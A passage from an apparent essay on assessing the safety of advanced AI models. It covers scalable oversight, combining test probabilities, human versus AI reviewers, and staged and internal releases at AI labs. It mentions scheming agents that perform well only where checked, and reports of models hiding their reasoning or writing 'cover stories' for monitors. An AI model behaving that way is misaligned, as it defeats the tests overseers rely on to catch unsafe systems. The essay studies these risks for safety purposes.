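Carlsmith suggests gathering evidence from tasks of increasing difficulty. If people can check physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train an agent on level one and test it on level two. Success there is some evidence that it will also do well at level three. This doesn't work with a scheming agent, which could perform well wherever people can check and badly elsewhere. Even without scheming, people have to guess that level three differs from level two in the same way level two differs from level one.

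The other alternative is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two agents argue about whether a paper's conclusion is right until they reach one small point that the conclusion depends on, and a person judges only that point. Other methods split a large question into many small ones and combine the answers.

Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions helps only if those questions are easier to judge than the whole. One of them might be how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to a naturally trained one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about whether the system is safe.

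Combining the answers is a further obstacle. In a deductive argument, a false conclusion requires at least one false premise or faulty step, so a judge can reject the argument by finding the error. A safety assessment, however, combines probabilities, and the result can be wrong even when each probability is right. In the earlier example, a judge could check all five 10% miss rates and find no mistake. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way of dealing with connections between the probabilities.

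The company could train agents to do the combining. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on predictions about groups of related events whose outcomes eventually become known. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another searches for them with AI help. Like planting test errors in an analyst's queue, this has the weakness that the planted errors may not resemble real ones.

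### If people judge badly too

Bowkis and colleagues don't argue that people should keep the overall safety assessment, and their argument doesn't support that conclusion, because leaving a task to humans doesn't correct systematic flaws in human judgment about it.

The assessment of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report shows how people can make mistakes when judging safety. The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Since the model had reached the top of most of the tests, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the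 risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

An agent would probably have caught the missing answer. It's less clear whether it would have judged how much weight the survey deserved better than Anthropic did. When Claude reviewed the August assessment, it raised a concern that Mowshowitz shares, that Anthropic's training might improve its models' results on alignment assessments without making the models safer to the same degree. So an AI reviewer can raise a serious objection to its own developer's argument, though this doesn't show that it would raise every serious objection.

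Ability is therefore a weak reason either to keep this task human or to automate it. To compare people with machines at the task, researchers would need many powerful models already known to be safe or unsafe, and they don't have them. As substitutes, Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and research projects that finished after an agent's training data ends. An agent that did better than people on both would be a strong candidate to write at least a first draft of the assessment.

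Independence is a better reason to involve people for now. In the example of the five tests, even a reviewer who caught only half of the unsafe models that passed all five would halve the danger. Another developer's model or a reliable way of reading a model's internal reasoning could also provide outside evidence, but people are currently one of the easier sources.

### Deciding on release

An assessment estimates how likely a model is to be unsafe. Whether to accept that risk on the public's behalf is a question of authority, so people would still make that decision no matter how good agents became at estimating the risk.

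An executive with the authority to approve a release may still rely on a wrong estimate. If she puts the chance that the model is unsafe at one in 400,000, she might approve a release that she would have refused at one in 81. She could ask for the estimate under several assumptions about the weaknesses the tests share. If all five tests always failed together, for example, the chance would be about one in 41. From the range of one in 400,000 to one in 41, she would see that the decision depends mostly on how often the tests fail together, which nobody has measured.

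People at AI laboratories are arguing about such decisions now. Six days before Anthropic announced its pause, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

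Some sources describe models that hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If these accounts are accurate, such behavior could defeat several tests at once, because many tests depend on reading what a model writes as it works.

The sources were anonymous, and their fears don't prove that the models are unsafe. But employees who own shares in their company stand to lose money from a delay, so their warnings are more informative than their reassurances would be.

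The companies' leaders have also disagreed. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic concluded that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. They were judging different models, so both could have been right. Axios quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". At the time, both companies were preparing to go public, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework it uses for these decisions.

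A company can release a model in stages instead of all at once or not at all. Shortly before Astra's broad release, OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A staged release gives a company some of the direct feedback that Griffin finds missing, at a lower risk than a full release. It works better for dangers that appear gradually than for the danger of a model that behaves well until it has more power.

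An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," though some employees of AI companies would rather keep the strongest models internal. Axios reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. A model with that much access could interfere with the company's research or the training of its successors. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

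The decision to use a model internally therefore needs as much care as a public release, but it comes earlier, when there is less evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's review before internal use was much shorter than a full assessment and mostly consisted of discussions among key people. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. However, the company at first used Model 2 only in places with better controls.

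Outside reviewers could take part in these decisions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report. A review can also come too late to inform a release decision. METR published its criticism of the February assessment in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already in public use. The review could still correct the argument and influence the next report.
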